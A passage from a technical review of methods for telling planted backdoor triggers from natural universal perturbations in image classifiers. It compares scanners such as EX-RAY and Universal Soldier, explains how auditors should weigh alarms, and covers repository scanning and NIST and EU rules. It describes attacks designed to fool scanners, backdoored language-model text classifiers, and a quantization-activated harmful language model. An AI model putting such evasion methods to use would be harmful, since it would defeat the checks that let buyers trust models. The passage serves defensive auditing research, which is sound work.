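EX-RAY computes two masks. $M_1$ compares ordinary pictures of $V$ with ordinary pictures of $T$, and $M_2$ compares pictures of $V$ with the same pictures after the trigger has been added. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

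$$\textstyle\sum\min(M_1,M_2)\ >\ \beta\,\min\big(\sum M_1,\ \sum M_2\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The optimization can return two different masks that do the same job, so EX-RAY also counts the trigger as natural if each mask can replace the other and still swap more than 80 percent of the decisions. If all the triggers found in a model are natural, EX-RAY reports the model as clean.

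Liu and colleagues tested ABS with and without EX-RAY on the public models from three TrojAI rounds and on 24 ImageNet models. Each arrow goes from the result for ABS alone to the result with EX-RAY added.

| Models and planted triggers | Poisoned models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 |
| Round 2, photo filters | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 |
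| Round 3, polygons | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 |
| Round 3, photo filters | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 |
| Round 4, photo filters | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 → 7 of 7 | 7 → 0 of 17 |

EX-RAY removed 78 to 100 percent of the false alarms and lost 0 to 30 percent of the correct detections. The first range is inflated because Liu and colleagues deliberately let ABS search for large triggers, which led it to flag as many as three quarters of the clean models. A stricter size limit would have prevented many of these false alarms without EX-RAY, but it would also have missed some planted triggers. The results on NIST's secret test sets are more convincing, with EX-RAY raising the AUROC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in Round 2 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in Round 4. EX-RAY also helped Neural Cleanse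 on the Round 2 models, cutting its false alarms from 332 to 73, although its correct detections fell from 180 to 127.

The 17 clean ImageNet models came from PyTorch's public collection, where Tao and colleagues later found strong natural triggers. In a harder test, Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patterns of up to 4,000 pixels, about 8 percent of the picture, and it wrongly flagged 16 of the 17 models. EX-RAY reduced these false alarms to 3 but missed one of six poisoned models.

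They also reported two failures. In one poisoned model, the victim and target classes differed mainly in border color, red or white, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. EX-RAY misclassified it as a natural trigger. The other failure was on a clean model with two classes so similar that almost any small change made the model classify one as the other. The pattern that ABS found didn't resemble the features that separate the classes, so EX-RAY didn't filter out the false alarm. The random-looking natural patterns that Tao and colleagues found in a ResNet-50 might cause the same problem.

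An attacker can cause the first failure on purpose. Liu and colleagues trained models to process triggered pictures much like genuine pictures of the target class. EX-RAY still detected these models, but its false alarm rate on 20 clean models rose from 0 to 65 percent as the attack got stronger. At the setting that produced the 65 percent rate, the poisoned model's accuracy fell to 82 percent, from 89 percent at the weakest setting, which might make a buyer suspicious. A still stronger setting reduced accuracy to 10 percent, no better than guessing.

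### Trying the trigger on a repaired copy

Testing a suspicious pattern on a clean model helps show whether the pattern needs a backdoor to work, but an auditor may not have a clean model for the same task. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Lukas and Kerschbaum proposed making a substitute by repairing a copy of the suspect model. They expected universal perturbations to work on both the original and the copy, because the two are so similar, and planted triggers to work only on the original.

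Two other experiments give this assumption some support. Zhu and colleagues found that universal perturbations still work well on repaired models. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models to ignore the triggers a scanner had found, then searched again. The average size of the smallest working trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the poisoned models, but only from 26 to 60 in the clean ones. In this small sample, natural triggers were harder to remove.

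To repair the copy, Lukas and Kerschbaum retrain it on a small set of trusted pictures. They keep its weights close to the original's while pushing it to represent the classes differently inside the network. The aim is to preserve what the trusted pictures require and disrupt everything else, including the backdoor. For each class $c$, they then search for a pattern $\tau$ that solves

$$\min_\tau\ \mathbb E_x\big[-\log \mathrm{Pr}_{\text{original}}(c\mid x\oplus\tau)\;-\;\log \mathrm{Pr}_{\text{repaired}}(y\mid x\oplus\tau)\big],$$

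where $y$ is the correct class of $x$. The first term is the one Neural Cleanse uses. The second penalizes any pattern that also fools the repaired copy.

In their example from a CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse recovered a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane", a class nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an airplane. It should also fool the repaired copy, which still has to recognize airplanes, so the new search would reject it.

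The score for each class is meant to measure how differently the two models respond to the recovered pattern. The published formula takes the pattern's success rate on the original model and subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy. This seems to be a mistake, because a planted trigger that works perfectly on the original and not at all on the copy would score close to zero. Subtracting the pattern's success rate on the copy would match the paper's explanation.

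The results depended heavily on the dataset. For six attacks on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.65 to 0.76, better than Neural Cleanse achieved in the patch experiments but far from reliable. On ImageNet it was 0.95 or higher for four of the attacks, although Lukas and Kerschbaum trained only three models per setting there. They don't report a false alarm rate at a fixed threshold.

The two exceptions on ImageNet were WaNet, with an AUROC of 0.63, and an attack that uses adversarial perturbations as triggers, with 0.55. The WaNet trigger worked on only 20 percent of pictures, so there was little to detect. The second result points to a weakness in the method. If a planted trigger is also an adversarial pattern, part of its effect is natural and may survive the repair, and the search then penalizes it as it would any universal perturbation. Lukas and Kerschbaum also built an attack that combines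 such a trigger with direct control over the model's weights. Its trigger still worked on at least 75 percent of pictures after the repair, and the AUROC was at most 0.66.

The method should work well on a clean model with a strong natural trigger, as long as the trigger survives the repair. But it searches for patterns that fool one model and not the other, and any retraining creates some differences between the two. It could therefore find a pattern that exploits a side effect of the repair in a model that never had a backdoor. The low AUROC on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this, though Lukas and Kerschbaum didn't investigate it.

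### Starting from a universal perturbation

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) use universal perturbations to find backdoors. They assume that reaching a backdoor's target class takes a smaller universal perturbation than reaching a clean class, because the backdoor has given the model a shortcut.

Universal Soldier first computes a targeted universal perturbation for every class, using only 300 to 500 clean pictures. It then splits each perturbation into a mask and a pattern and improves both, much as Neural Cleanse does, but with an extra term that keeps the altered picture similar to the original. A class is suspicious if its final pattern is unusually small. In one poisoned model, the pattern for the target class had a norm of 4.49, compared with an average of 53.76 for the other classes.

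The main test of Universal Soldier covered 240 models, 175 poisoned and 65 clean. The published tables add up to 171 poisoned models found, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160, and there were no false alarms. Neural Cleanse found 148 of the same 175 poisoned models. Of the 27 it missed, 15 were poisoned by a single attack whose trigger changes from picture to picture, and Universal Soldier found all 15.

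This is good evidence that the new starting point helps the search find planted triggers, but not that the method handles natural triggers better, because Neural Cleanse also raised no false alarms on the 65 clean models. All of these models had ten classes, and none of the clean ones was an ImageNet model.

On German traffic signs, with 43 classes, Universal Soldier flagged 3 of 15 clean models and missed 5 of 30 poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse also flagged 3 clean models but missed no poisoned ones. Xu and colleagues attribute the misses to the small number of pictures, fewer than ten per class. They also think some classes in larger datasets have features strong enough to produce patterns as small as a planted trigger.

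That explanation applies to natural triggers in general. Universal Soldier still relies on trigger size, so it cannot reject a small natural trigger, and a better starting point may even help it find one. A planted trigger that resembles the target class isn't a problem in itself, provided it is small. Xu and colleagues also suggest saving time by reusing one perturbation for several similar models. This fits poorly with their own argument, because a perturbation computed on one model can't contain information about a backdoor that exists only in another.

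### Suppressing the features of the class itself

A class can stand out in a scan because of a backdoor or because its ordinary features are unusually strong. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) proposes suppressing the ordinary features during the scan. Little should then remain for a clean class, while the trigger's effect should remain for a backdoor's target class.

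They motivate this with a classifier that scores class $k$ by a weighted sum $w_k\cdot x$. Suppose that training builds $w_k$ entirely from pictures of class $k$, except that the target class $t$ also receives a poisoned picture, which adds a component $b_\perp$ that the genuine pictures of $t$ can't produce. Now search for the input of length 1 with the highest score, but allow only inputs at right angles to every training picture of the class:

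$$\max_{\|x\|=1,\ x\perp \text{class }k}\ w_k\cdot x=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } k \text{ is a clean class,}\\ \|b_\perp\| & \text{if } k=t .\end{cases}$$

Only the target class has a score above zero, however strong the features of the other classes are.

The example oversimplifies even simple classifiers. Yang and colleagues say that the assumption about $w_k$ holds for the multi-class perceptron and the support vector machine, but the usual versions of both also subtract pictures of other classes from $w_k$, so clean classes wouldn't score exactly zero. The assumption also rules out natural triggers, because under it a clean class's weights contain only that class's own pictures.

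In a deep network, the method replaces the strict requirement with a penalty. It takes ten clean pictures of each class and learns a mask $v_t$ for the features $g(x)$ in the last convolutional layer. The masked features have to be enough to recognize class $t$, and the remaining features must not be. For a candidate input $x'$, the penalty is the average over the clean pictures $x$ of class $t$ of

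$$\max\big(0,\ \cos\big(g(x'),\,v_t\odot g(x)\big)\big).$$

The penalty is high when the candidate has the same internal features as genuine members of the class. Any optimization-based scanner can add this penalty to its objective.

Yang and colleagues added it to three scanners: Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and the one from *MM-BD* (2022). PT-RED looks for the smallest fixed perturbation that makes the model classify pictures of one class as another. The *MM-BD* scanner searches for any input, not just an altered version of an existing picture, that gives a class the largest possible lead over the next highest-scoring class. It assumes that a backdoor makes the model overconfident about the target class.

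For each dataset, they trained ten clean models and ten poisoned models per attack, and scanned every model five times. The table gives percentages of scans, first for the scanner alone and then with the penalty. The detection rates are averages over 7 to 11 attacks, and a detection counts only if the scanner identifies the right target class.

| Scanner | Dataset | False alarms | Detections, trigger works on all classes | Detections, trigger meant for some classes |
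|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | CIFAR-10 | 28 → 30 | 55 → 69 | 43 → 59 |
| Neural Cleanse | Traffic signs | 38 → 26 | 64 → 73 | 50 → 65 |
| Neural Cleanse | Tiny ImageNet | 90 → 72 | 58 → 64 | 64 → 74 |
| PT-RED | CIFAR-10 | 38 → 28 | 45 → 56 | 56 → 63 |
| PT-RED | Traffic signs | 58 → 34 | 60 → 70 | 32 → 49 |
| PT-RED | Tiny ImageNet | 0 → 0 | 43 → 61 | 56 → 69 |
| MM-BD | CIFAR-10 | 14 → 4 | 72 → 85 | 27 → 70 |
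| MM-BD | Traffic signs | 24 → 14 | 64 → 83 | 46 → 79 |
| MM-BD | Tiny ImageNet | 22 → 12 | 69 → 82 | 45 → 75 |

The penalty raised the average detection rate in every row and increased false alarms in only one, by a single scan. More sensitive scanners usually raise more false alarms, so improving both measures is an advance. UNICORN, which recovered many kinds of planted trigger in its own paper, flagged clean models in about half of the scans in these tests.

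The false alarm rates are less precise than they look. The fifty scans cover only ten models, so they aren't independent tests. On CIFAR-10, the drop from 14 to 4 percent is a drop from 7 false alarms to 2, and one or two unusual models could account for the whole difference.

The detection rates are low partly because Yang and colleagues used roughly the smallest amount of poison that still made each attack work. With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, MM-BD with the penalty had detection rates of 88 to 100 percent on four attacks that are usually hard to find. Yang and colleagues also devised an attack that is harder to detect. The attacker chooses which classes the trigger should affect, then puts the trigger on some pictures of other classes and labels these correctly, so that the model learns to respond to the trigger mainly on the chosen classes. For a small patch on CIFAR-10,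 this reduced the detection rate from 96 to 70 percent, and to 46 percent with three times as many of these correctly labelled pictures. On a vision transformer, MM-BD detected this attack in none of the scans without the penalty and in 20 percent with it.

### Triggers made from the target class

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on a case where it should fail, a planted trigger made of features of the target class. For the class "dog", they blended pieces of a dog's face into other pictures at seven strengths. MM-BD with the penalty found the right class in every scan at the four weakest strengths and in 90 percent of scans at the strongest.

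This is better than the theory predicts. At the strongest setting, the internal features of triggered pictures were almost as similar to those of real dogs (0.64) as real dogs' features were to one another (0.67). Yang and colleagues don't report how MM-BD did without the penalty, so the backdoor may have been easy to find. The similarity did matter in at least one other case, an attack called Bpp that reduces the number of colours in the picture. Among the eight main attacks on CIFAR-10 whose triggers work on all classes, Bpp had the greatest similarity (0.63), and MM-BD with the penalty detected it least often, in 36 percent of scans.

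In *CSO-LLM* (June 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues adapted the method to language models that classify text and found a clear failure. They poisoned models that judge film reviews, using positive words as triggers for the answer "positive". Two versions of the method found 8 and 10 of 10 backdoors when the trigger was "magnificent", but neither found any when it was "fabulous magnificent". This attack has drawbacks for the attacker, however. In these models, other positive words such as "excellent" also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42 percent, and a simple filter for words that don't fit the text removed the trigger.

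In the opposite case, a clean model with an unusually strong natural trigger, the result depends on which features the trigger uses. The penalty should suppress a pattern that looks like antlers, because antlers are a feature of real deer. It may not suppress a pattern that makes the model predict "deer" through features that real deer rarely show. The method may also miss some genuine features, since it learns each class's features from only ten pictures.

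### Allowing for the number of classes

The anomaly index does not account for the number of classes. MM-BD instead uses an order-statistic test, which compares the most extreme value with how extreme the top value among that many classes is expected to be.

Li and colleagues describe the test as follows. Suppose a scan gives each of $K$ classes a number that is larger for more suspicious classes, such as the margin in MM-BD. Set aside the largest number, $\mu$, and fit a probability distribution to the others. Let $G(\mu)$ be the probability that one draw from this distribution is at most $\mu$. Then

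$$p=1-G(\mu)^{K-1}$$

is the probability that the largest of $K-1$ independent draws exceeds $\mu$. The test reports a backdoor if $p$ is below a threshold such as 0.05.

If a class lies two standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution, $G(\mu)=0.977$. With 43 classes, $p$ is $1-0.977^{42}$, or about 0.62, so a value this extreme is unsurprising and the test doesn't flag the class. For $p$ to fall below 0.05, the class would have to lie about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean with 43 classes, or about 2.5 with ten.

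The exponent may come from an earlier version of the test in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020). That scanner searches for a pattern for every pair of classes and uses the reciprocal of the pattern's size, so small patterns give large numbers. The exponent accounts for the $K-1$ patterns that each possible target class has, one per source class. A further step accounts for the possibility that any of the $K$ classes is the target. When a scanner produces only one number per class, $K$ would be the more natural exponent, but the difference is small.

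The test needs enough classes to fit a distribution, so Li and colleagues use a fixed threshold for models with fewer than five classes. It also removes the largest value before fitting, which makes a clean model's classes look more uniform than they are and causes extra false alarms. If the scans by Yang and colleagues used the 0.05 threshold, MM-BD's false alarm rates of 14 to 24 percent suggest that the fit was often poor.

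More importantly, the test corrects only for chance. If one class in a clean model has an exceptional natural trigger, $p$ will correctly be small because that class does differ from the others, but the test can't show whether someone caused the difference.

### Using reference models or captured attacks

Some methods learn the difference between clean and poisoned models from examples instead of assuming a particular one. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) trained about 2,000 small networks, half of them poisoned, for each of four datasets. They then jointly optimized a few test images and a classifier that predicts whether a network is poisoned from its outputs on those images. The AUROC was between 0.94 and nearly 1 on new models with triggers that hadn't appeared in training. However, the new triggers were small patches of the same design as the training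 triggers, and few auditors could train hundreds of reference models for every task.

*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) starts from about ten inputs caught in a real attack. It separates each input into a clean picture and a trigger, identifies the trigger's type, and builds a scanner for that type. In an evaluation covering 2,532 models and ten attacks, these scanners were about 90 percent accurate. The method could help once an attack is known, but not against a type of trigger that nobody has caught yet.

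| Method | Assumed difference | Access needed | Main result | Case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EX-RAY (2021) | Natural triggers use the features that separate the two classes | Weights, a few clean pictures per class, another scanner | Removed 78–100% of false alarms, lost 0–30% of detections | Red trigger when one class has a red border; nearly identical classes |
| Repaired copy (2023) | Planted triggers don't survive repair | Weights, about 1% of the training data in trusted pictures | AUROC 0.65–0.76 on CIFAR-10, 0.55–1.00 on ImageNet | Adversarial pattern as planted trigger |
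| Universal Soldier (2023) | Planted triggers need less change | Weights, 300–500 clean pictures | 171 of 175 poisoned models found, 0 of 65 clean ones flagged | Small natural trigger; many classes with few pictures |
| Class Subspace Orthogonalization (2025) | Planted triggers work without the class's own features | Weights, ten clean pictures per class | With MM-BD, 4–14% false alarms and 70–85% detections | Trigger made of strong target-class words |
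| Universal Litmus Patterns (2020) | Learned from examples | Hundreds of clean and poisoned reference models | AUROC 0.94 to nearly 1 | Probably a type of backdoor missing from the reference models |
| BEAGLE (2023) | Learned from examples | About ten captured attack inputs | About 90% accuracy | A type of attack nobody has captured |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because each group used different models, attacks and settings. For example, Neural Cleanse raised no false alarms on the 65 clean CIFAR-10 models of Xu and colleagues, but flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 28 percent of the scans by Yang and colleagues. Attackers can also design backdoors to mislead trigger inversion, so detection rates for existing attacks are probably optimistic.

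None of these tests used clean models chosen for their strong natural triggers. The VGG16 network with a natural patch covering 0.9 percent of the picture would be an obvious candidate. EX-RAY's test on PyTorch's ImageNet models comes closest, but it covered only 17 clean models. Planted universal perturbations are also largely untested. The exception is the adversarial triggers that Lukas and Kerschbaum tried, which were the hardest for their method to detect on ImageNet.

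## What an auditor can conclude about someone else's model

When a scanner flags a model, the result supports only the claim that a small universal pattern exists, and even that needs checking. It doesn't show that an attacker could exploit the pattern or that someone planted it. Methods for separating planted from natural triggers can help determine whether the pattern was planted, but their error rates vary too much between datasets for an auditor to rely on one method alone.

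| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A small universal pattern exists | High success on pictures that the search didn't use, and people who still recognize those pictures |
| An attacker can exploit it | A test in the real system, and a way for the attacker to get the pattern into the input |
| Someone planted it | Evidence about how the model came to be, such as altered data, code or weights |

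Whether an attacker can exploit a trigger doesn't depend on whether someone planted it. A planted trigger may be useless because the camera blurs it, while a natural one may be easy to print and stick on a sign.

### Checking one flagged model

Suppose a company buys a classifier for 43 traffic signs, and a scanner finds a small pattern that makes the classifier label other signs as "speed limit 80". The company then gives an independent security firm full access to the model's weights. Jindal and colleagues designed CLIP-Inspector for this arrangement.

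The search tuned the pattern on one set of pictures, so the auditor should measure its success rate on fresh ones. If 90 of 100 fresh pictures end up in the flagged class, the true rate is probably between 83 and 94 percent. The auditor should also count how many pictures the model assigns to that class without the pattern, because a badly biased model can produce a high success rate even if the pattern has no effect. If the rate is still high after both checks and people can still recognize the signs with the pattern added, the auditor has found a working pattern.

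To find out whether an attacker could exploit a pattern, the auditor has to test it in the system that will use the model. For a car, this means printing the pattern and photographing it from different distances. On a website that accepts uploaded pictures, the attacker can edit the pixels directly. Reese and colleagues point out that a patch in the background of a real scene has to fit the scene's geometry, a constraint that digital patches don't have. They also note that the plausibility of an attack is hard to estimate automatically.

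A modest success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30 percent chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent.

A pattern's success rate is weak evidence of where it came from. In a 2024 competition that TrojAI researchers entered, the organizers had planted 16 triggers in one ImageNet network. The patch triggers worked on 92 to 98 percent of pictures, but the triggers that were ordinary objects, such as a fork or a chair, worked on only 18 to 43 percent. The natural VGG16 patch that Tao and colleagues found worked on nearly 94 percent, so a planted trigger can be much weaker than a natural one.

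The content of the pattern can be a better clue. One trigger in the competition was a clownfish that made the network output "albatross", an association it seems unlikely to learn from ordinary photographs. The TrojAI team's method, FEUD, used an image generator to make recovered triggers clearer, and 92 percent of survey participants then picked out the clownfish from eight options. But when the planted trigger was a wood-grain texture, FEUD described birds on a branch, and only 5 percent identified the trigger. This shows that an image generator can turn a vague pattern into a convincing picture of the wrong thing. The competition had no clean network, so its results don't show how often the generator would make this mistake with natural triggers.

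### Comparison with independent models

The auditor can next try the pattern on other models with the same design and task. If it works on models the supplier had no access to, it doesn't depend on a backdoor, which suggests a natural origin. Failure is less conclusive, as the experiments with known triggers showed.

This reasoning fails if all the models were trained on the same poisoned data. They then all have the backdoor, so the pattern works on every one and the auditor wrongly concludes that the pattern is natural.

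Models from different suppliers could realistically share the same poison. Some large picture collections are lists of links to other people's servers. Reese and colleagues describe research presented in 2023 showing that an attacker can buy expired web domains in such a list and replace the pictures. Everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the same poison. Developers also often adapt the same published model, so five models from five suppliers may all derive from one. IARPA's November 2024 programme sheet, *TrojAI*, warns that backdoors may persist through this adaptation.

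The safest reference models are trained from scratch on a different collection of pictures. But they share fewer natural weaknesses with the suspect model, so a natural pattern is more likely to fail on them and look planted. An auditor can instead use the same collection and check its files against cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes this as a basic check against hijacked domains. The check can't reveal poison that was already there when the publisher computed the hashes.

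### Thresholds from known clean models

An anomaly index above 2 doesn't tell the auditor how often clean models of this kind reach the same value. To find out, the auditor can scan $n$ models known to be clean and count how many, $m$, score at least as high as the suspect. If the suspect is also clean and otherwise comparable, the probability of a rank this extreme is at most

$$p=\frac{m+1}{n+1}.$$

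With 19 clean models, $p$ can't be lower than 0.05, and with 99 the minimum is 0.01. Strong evidence therefore requires many reference models that closely resemble the suspect model. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors were robust to changes in network design and source data but extremely sensitive to learning rates, the number of training epochs and the model's accuracy.

Jindal and colleagues also recommend that, when a small set of labelled models is available, the fixed threshold of 2 be replaced with the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. This weights the two rates equally, which is a poor choice when clean models vastly outnumber poisoned ones. An auditor who scans a whole repository should set a very low limit on the false alarm rate and accept whatever detection rate that limit allows.

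As with the order-statistic test, even a tiny $p$ can't distinguish a planted trigger from an unusually strong natural one.

### Records of how the supplier made the model

To show that someone planted the pattern, the auditor needs evidence about the model's history, such as a group of mislabelled training pictures that contain the pattern, a code change that inserts it, or delivered weights that differ from those the training run produced. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an attack on a deployed model back to the training examples responsible. This technique requires the training set, which a buyer usually doesn't have.

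With good records, the auditor can repeat the training. If the new models consistently don't respond to the pattern, someone may have altered the original data, code or weights outside the recorded process. If they do respond, the cause is probably in the recorded data or procedure, but the response could still be a natural result of training, and any mislabelled pictures could be an honest mistake.

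Proof that someone planted a backdoor wouldn't necessarily incriminate the supplier, because the poison may have come from outside the company or from a single employee. Reese and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, had allegedly sabotaged a model's training.

Suppose the traffic-sign pattern works on 90 percent of fresh pictures, still works when printed, and fails on five clean reference models. Suppose also that the supplier has kept no training records. The auditor can say that the pattern exists and that an attacker could exploit it. Someone may have planted it, but the evidence doesn't prove that. The missing records aren't evidence of tampering, since an honest supplier may not have kept any.

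### How many alarms are right

The probability that a flagged model is poisoned also depends on how rare poisoned models are. Assume that a repository has 10,000 models, of which 10 are poisoned, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of the poisoned models and wrongly flags 8 percent of the clean ones. These rates are assumptions, not measurements of any particular scanner. The scanner then flags 9 poisoned models and about 799 clean ones, so the share of correct alarms is

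$$\frac{9}{9+799}\approx 1.1\%.$$

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of poisoned models, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, an alarm changes the odds that a model is poisoned to

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}.$$

Here $d/f$ is 11.25, so the alarm raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1 to 1.1 percent, which is far too low for an accusation. If the auditor had good reason to start at 10 percent, such as a tip about the supplier, the same alarm would raise the probability to 56 percent.

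For half of the alarms to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a scanner meets this rate, an auditor would have to run it on around 3,300 clean models without a single false alarm. The first twelve rounds of TrojAI had 1,730 clean test models in total.

Accuracy figures in papers can hide this problem because test collections contain so many poisoned models. CLIP-Inspector, for example, classified 47 of 50 models correctly, but only ten of the 50 were clean, and it flagged one of those. At the same rates, it would flag about 10 poisoned models and 999 clean ones in the assumed repository. This estimate is rough, but even a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms.

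Further checks can make the remaining alarms more likely to be right. For example, the auditor could test each pattern on independent models and clear the original model if the pattern also works on them. If 80 percent of the natural patterns behind the 799 false alarms pass this test, compared with 5 percent of planted ones, about 160 clean and 9 poisoned models remain, so about 5 percent of the remaining alarms are right. The auditor would have far fewer models to investigate, but most of their suppliers would still be innocent.

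Nobody knows what share of models are poisoned. Reese and colleagues report that tests of repository models with TrojAI's detection methods haven't identified any coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee safety. If poisoned models are rarer than assumed here, a smaller share of alarms will be correct.

### What a clean result leaves open

Under the same assumptions, 9,191 clean models and one poisoned model pass the scan. Passing therefore lowers the probability that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,200. This holds only for backdoors that the scanner catches 90 percent of the time. If the scanner flags some other type of backdoor no more often than it flags clean models, the auditor learns nothing about that type from a pass.

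Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion can work poorly when several triggers share a target class or when a trigger looks like ordinary data. They also tested TrojAI detectors on language models whose planted triggers worked less reliably than usual. On question-answering models from 2023, most detectors did almost as well as they had with the usual triggers, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05. On larger language models from 2024, the four best detectors had perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in the official test set, but the worst of the four did little better than guessing when the triggers were less reliable. Only 12 of these larger models had the less reliable triggers, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

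The result also applies only to the version the auditor scanned. Many users quantize a model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that an attacker can build a language model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantization. The auditor should therefore scan the version the buyer will run.

Nor does a pass mean that the model resists universal perturbations, because no class stands out if they all have small natural triggers.

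### Does it matter who made the trigger?

There is a good case for ignoring a trigger's origin when deciding whether a model is safe to use. A car that misreads a stop sign is equally dangerous whether or not anyone planned it. An attacker can compute a natural trigger from the model's weights, and sometimes from similar training data alone. Reese and colleagues considered the success rates of some natural patches concerning, even though the planted triggers worked better. On this view, the buyer should harden the model against any strong pattern, even before learning its origin.

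One reason to care about a trigger's origin is that whoever planted it already has a secret, working attack, may have sold it, and doesn't need access to the finished model. Nobody has this advantage with a natural trigger. The advantage is large when the model's weights and data are private, and smaller when the model is public and anyone can search it for triggers.

Intent also affects how far the buyer can trust the supplier. A supplier that planted one trigger may have planted others that the scan missed, and its other models become suspect. If the trigger is natural, the supplier may have been careless or may have trained the model in the usual way. Treating the two cases alike would blame honest suppliers for a weakness that Tao and colleagues found in every ordinary model they examined.

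That finding also complicates the case for ignoring a trigger's origin, because a buyer who rejects a model over a natural trigger will probably replace it with another model that has one. Buyers therefore need to know whether a trigger was planted before they decide to change supplier, though not before they decide to harden the model.

### Repair and TrojAI's recommendations

Removing a known backdoor doesn't guarantee that a model is free of weaknesses. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair.

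For image classifiers, TrojAI measured repairs with a fidelity score,

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ACC}_{\text{before}}},$$

where ASR is the planted trigger's attack success rate and ACC the accuracy on clean pictures. One method trained a separate network to correct the suspect model's internal activity while it runs, using 300 reference pictures. It scored 0.94 on traffic-sign models, compared with 0.52 for simply removing some weights, but the planted triggers still worked on 7 percent of pictures.

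For clean models, the programme set the first factor to 1, so only accuracy counted. A repair could get a perfect score on a clean model without weakening any of its natural triggers. The score makes sense for a programme about sabotage, but a buyer who cares about safety in use would need to run a new search for patterns on the repaired model.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test AI models before using them in critical systems. They also recommend that organizations keep investing in new defences and combine safeguards, including careful data sourcing, provenance checks, runtime filters on inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring. This advice fits the evidence on scanners, since provenance checks can supply the history that a scan lacks and monitoring can catch some attacks that a scan missed. These recommendations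 don't cover how much evidence an auditor needs before calling a model poisoned.

### What repositories scan for

Hugging Face, the best-known public repository of AI models, scans its files mainly for malicious code rather than for backdoors in the models. According to *Malware Scanning*, the site runs a malware scanner on every file each time someone uploads a change. *Pickle Scanning* explains that pickle, a common file format for model weights, can run an attacker's code as soon as a user loads the file. The site lists the software components that each pickle file calls on, and advises users to download models from people they trust and to rely on signed uploads. A signature helps show who published a file but not how they trained the model.

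Outside companies also scan the files. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* guides describe a JFrog scanner that examines code inside model files, and another called Guardian, which Hugging Face says catches exploits in several file formats. Protect AI, which makes Guardian, reports 4 million models scanned in *4M Models Scanned*. One of Guardian's newer checks looks for archives that can write files where they shouldn't.

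Scanning a model file can stop it from attacking the user's computer, and might also reveal a backdoor built into the network's structure. But a backdoor learned from poisoned pictures consists only of ordinary-looking numbers in the weights, as do the weaknesses behind universal perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues write that conventional scanning of model files helps with some supply-chain risks, but that detecting poisoned models requires new approaches. Until such approaches exist, they suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the surrounding system to limit the damage its outputs can do.

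### How NIST and the EU classify the two

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 classifies universal perturbations as evasion (attacks on a finished model) and backdoors as poisoning (interference with the model or its training). It counts both as integrity violations, in which the attacker makes the system produce wrong outputs. The classification depends on what the attacker did, so an auditor who has found only a pattern can say that it threatens integrity but may not know which kind of attack to record.

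The word "trigger" can also mislead. Vassilev and colleagues use "universal adversarial triggers" for computed pieces of text that work with many different requests to a language model, although nobody planted them. Their taxonomy is voluntary and deliberately gives no guidance on how organizations should decide whether to use a model given these attacks.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act of 2024, which is binding, covers both kinds of attack. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, protective measures must address poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and flaws in the model. A planted trigger would usually fall under poisoning, and a universal perturbation under inputs designed to cause mistakes. A natural trigger that an auditor finds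 before anyone exploits it could also count as a model flaw.

The provider of a high-risk system therefore can't dismiss a dangerous pattern just because nobody planted it. But Article 15 doesn't set a success rate above which a pattern is unacceptable, or prescribe a particular scan. It also fits poorly when a provider plants a backdoor in its own system, because the provider isn't obviously an unauthorised third party. A buyer worried about that would have to look to other rules or to the contract.
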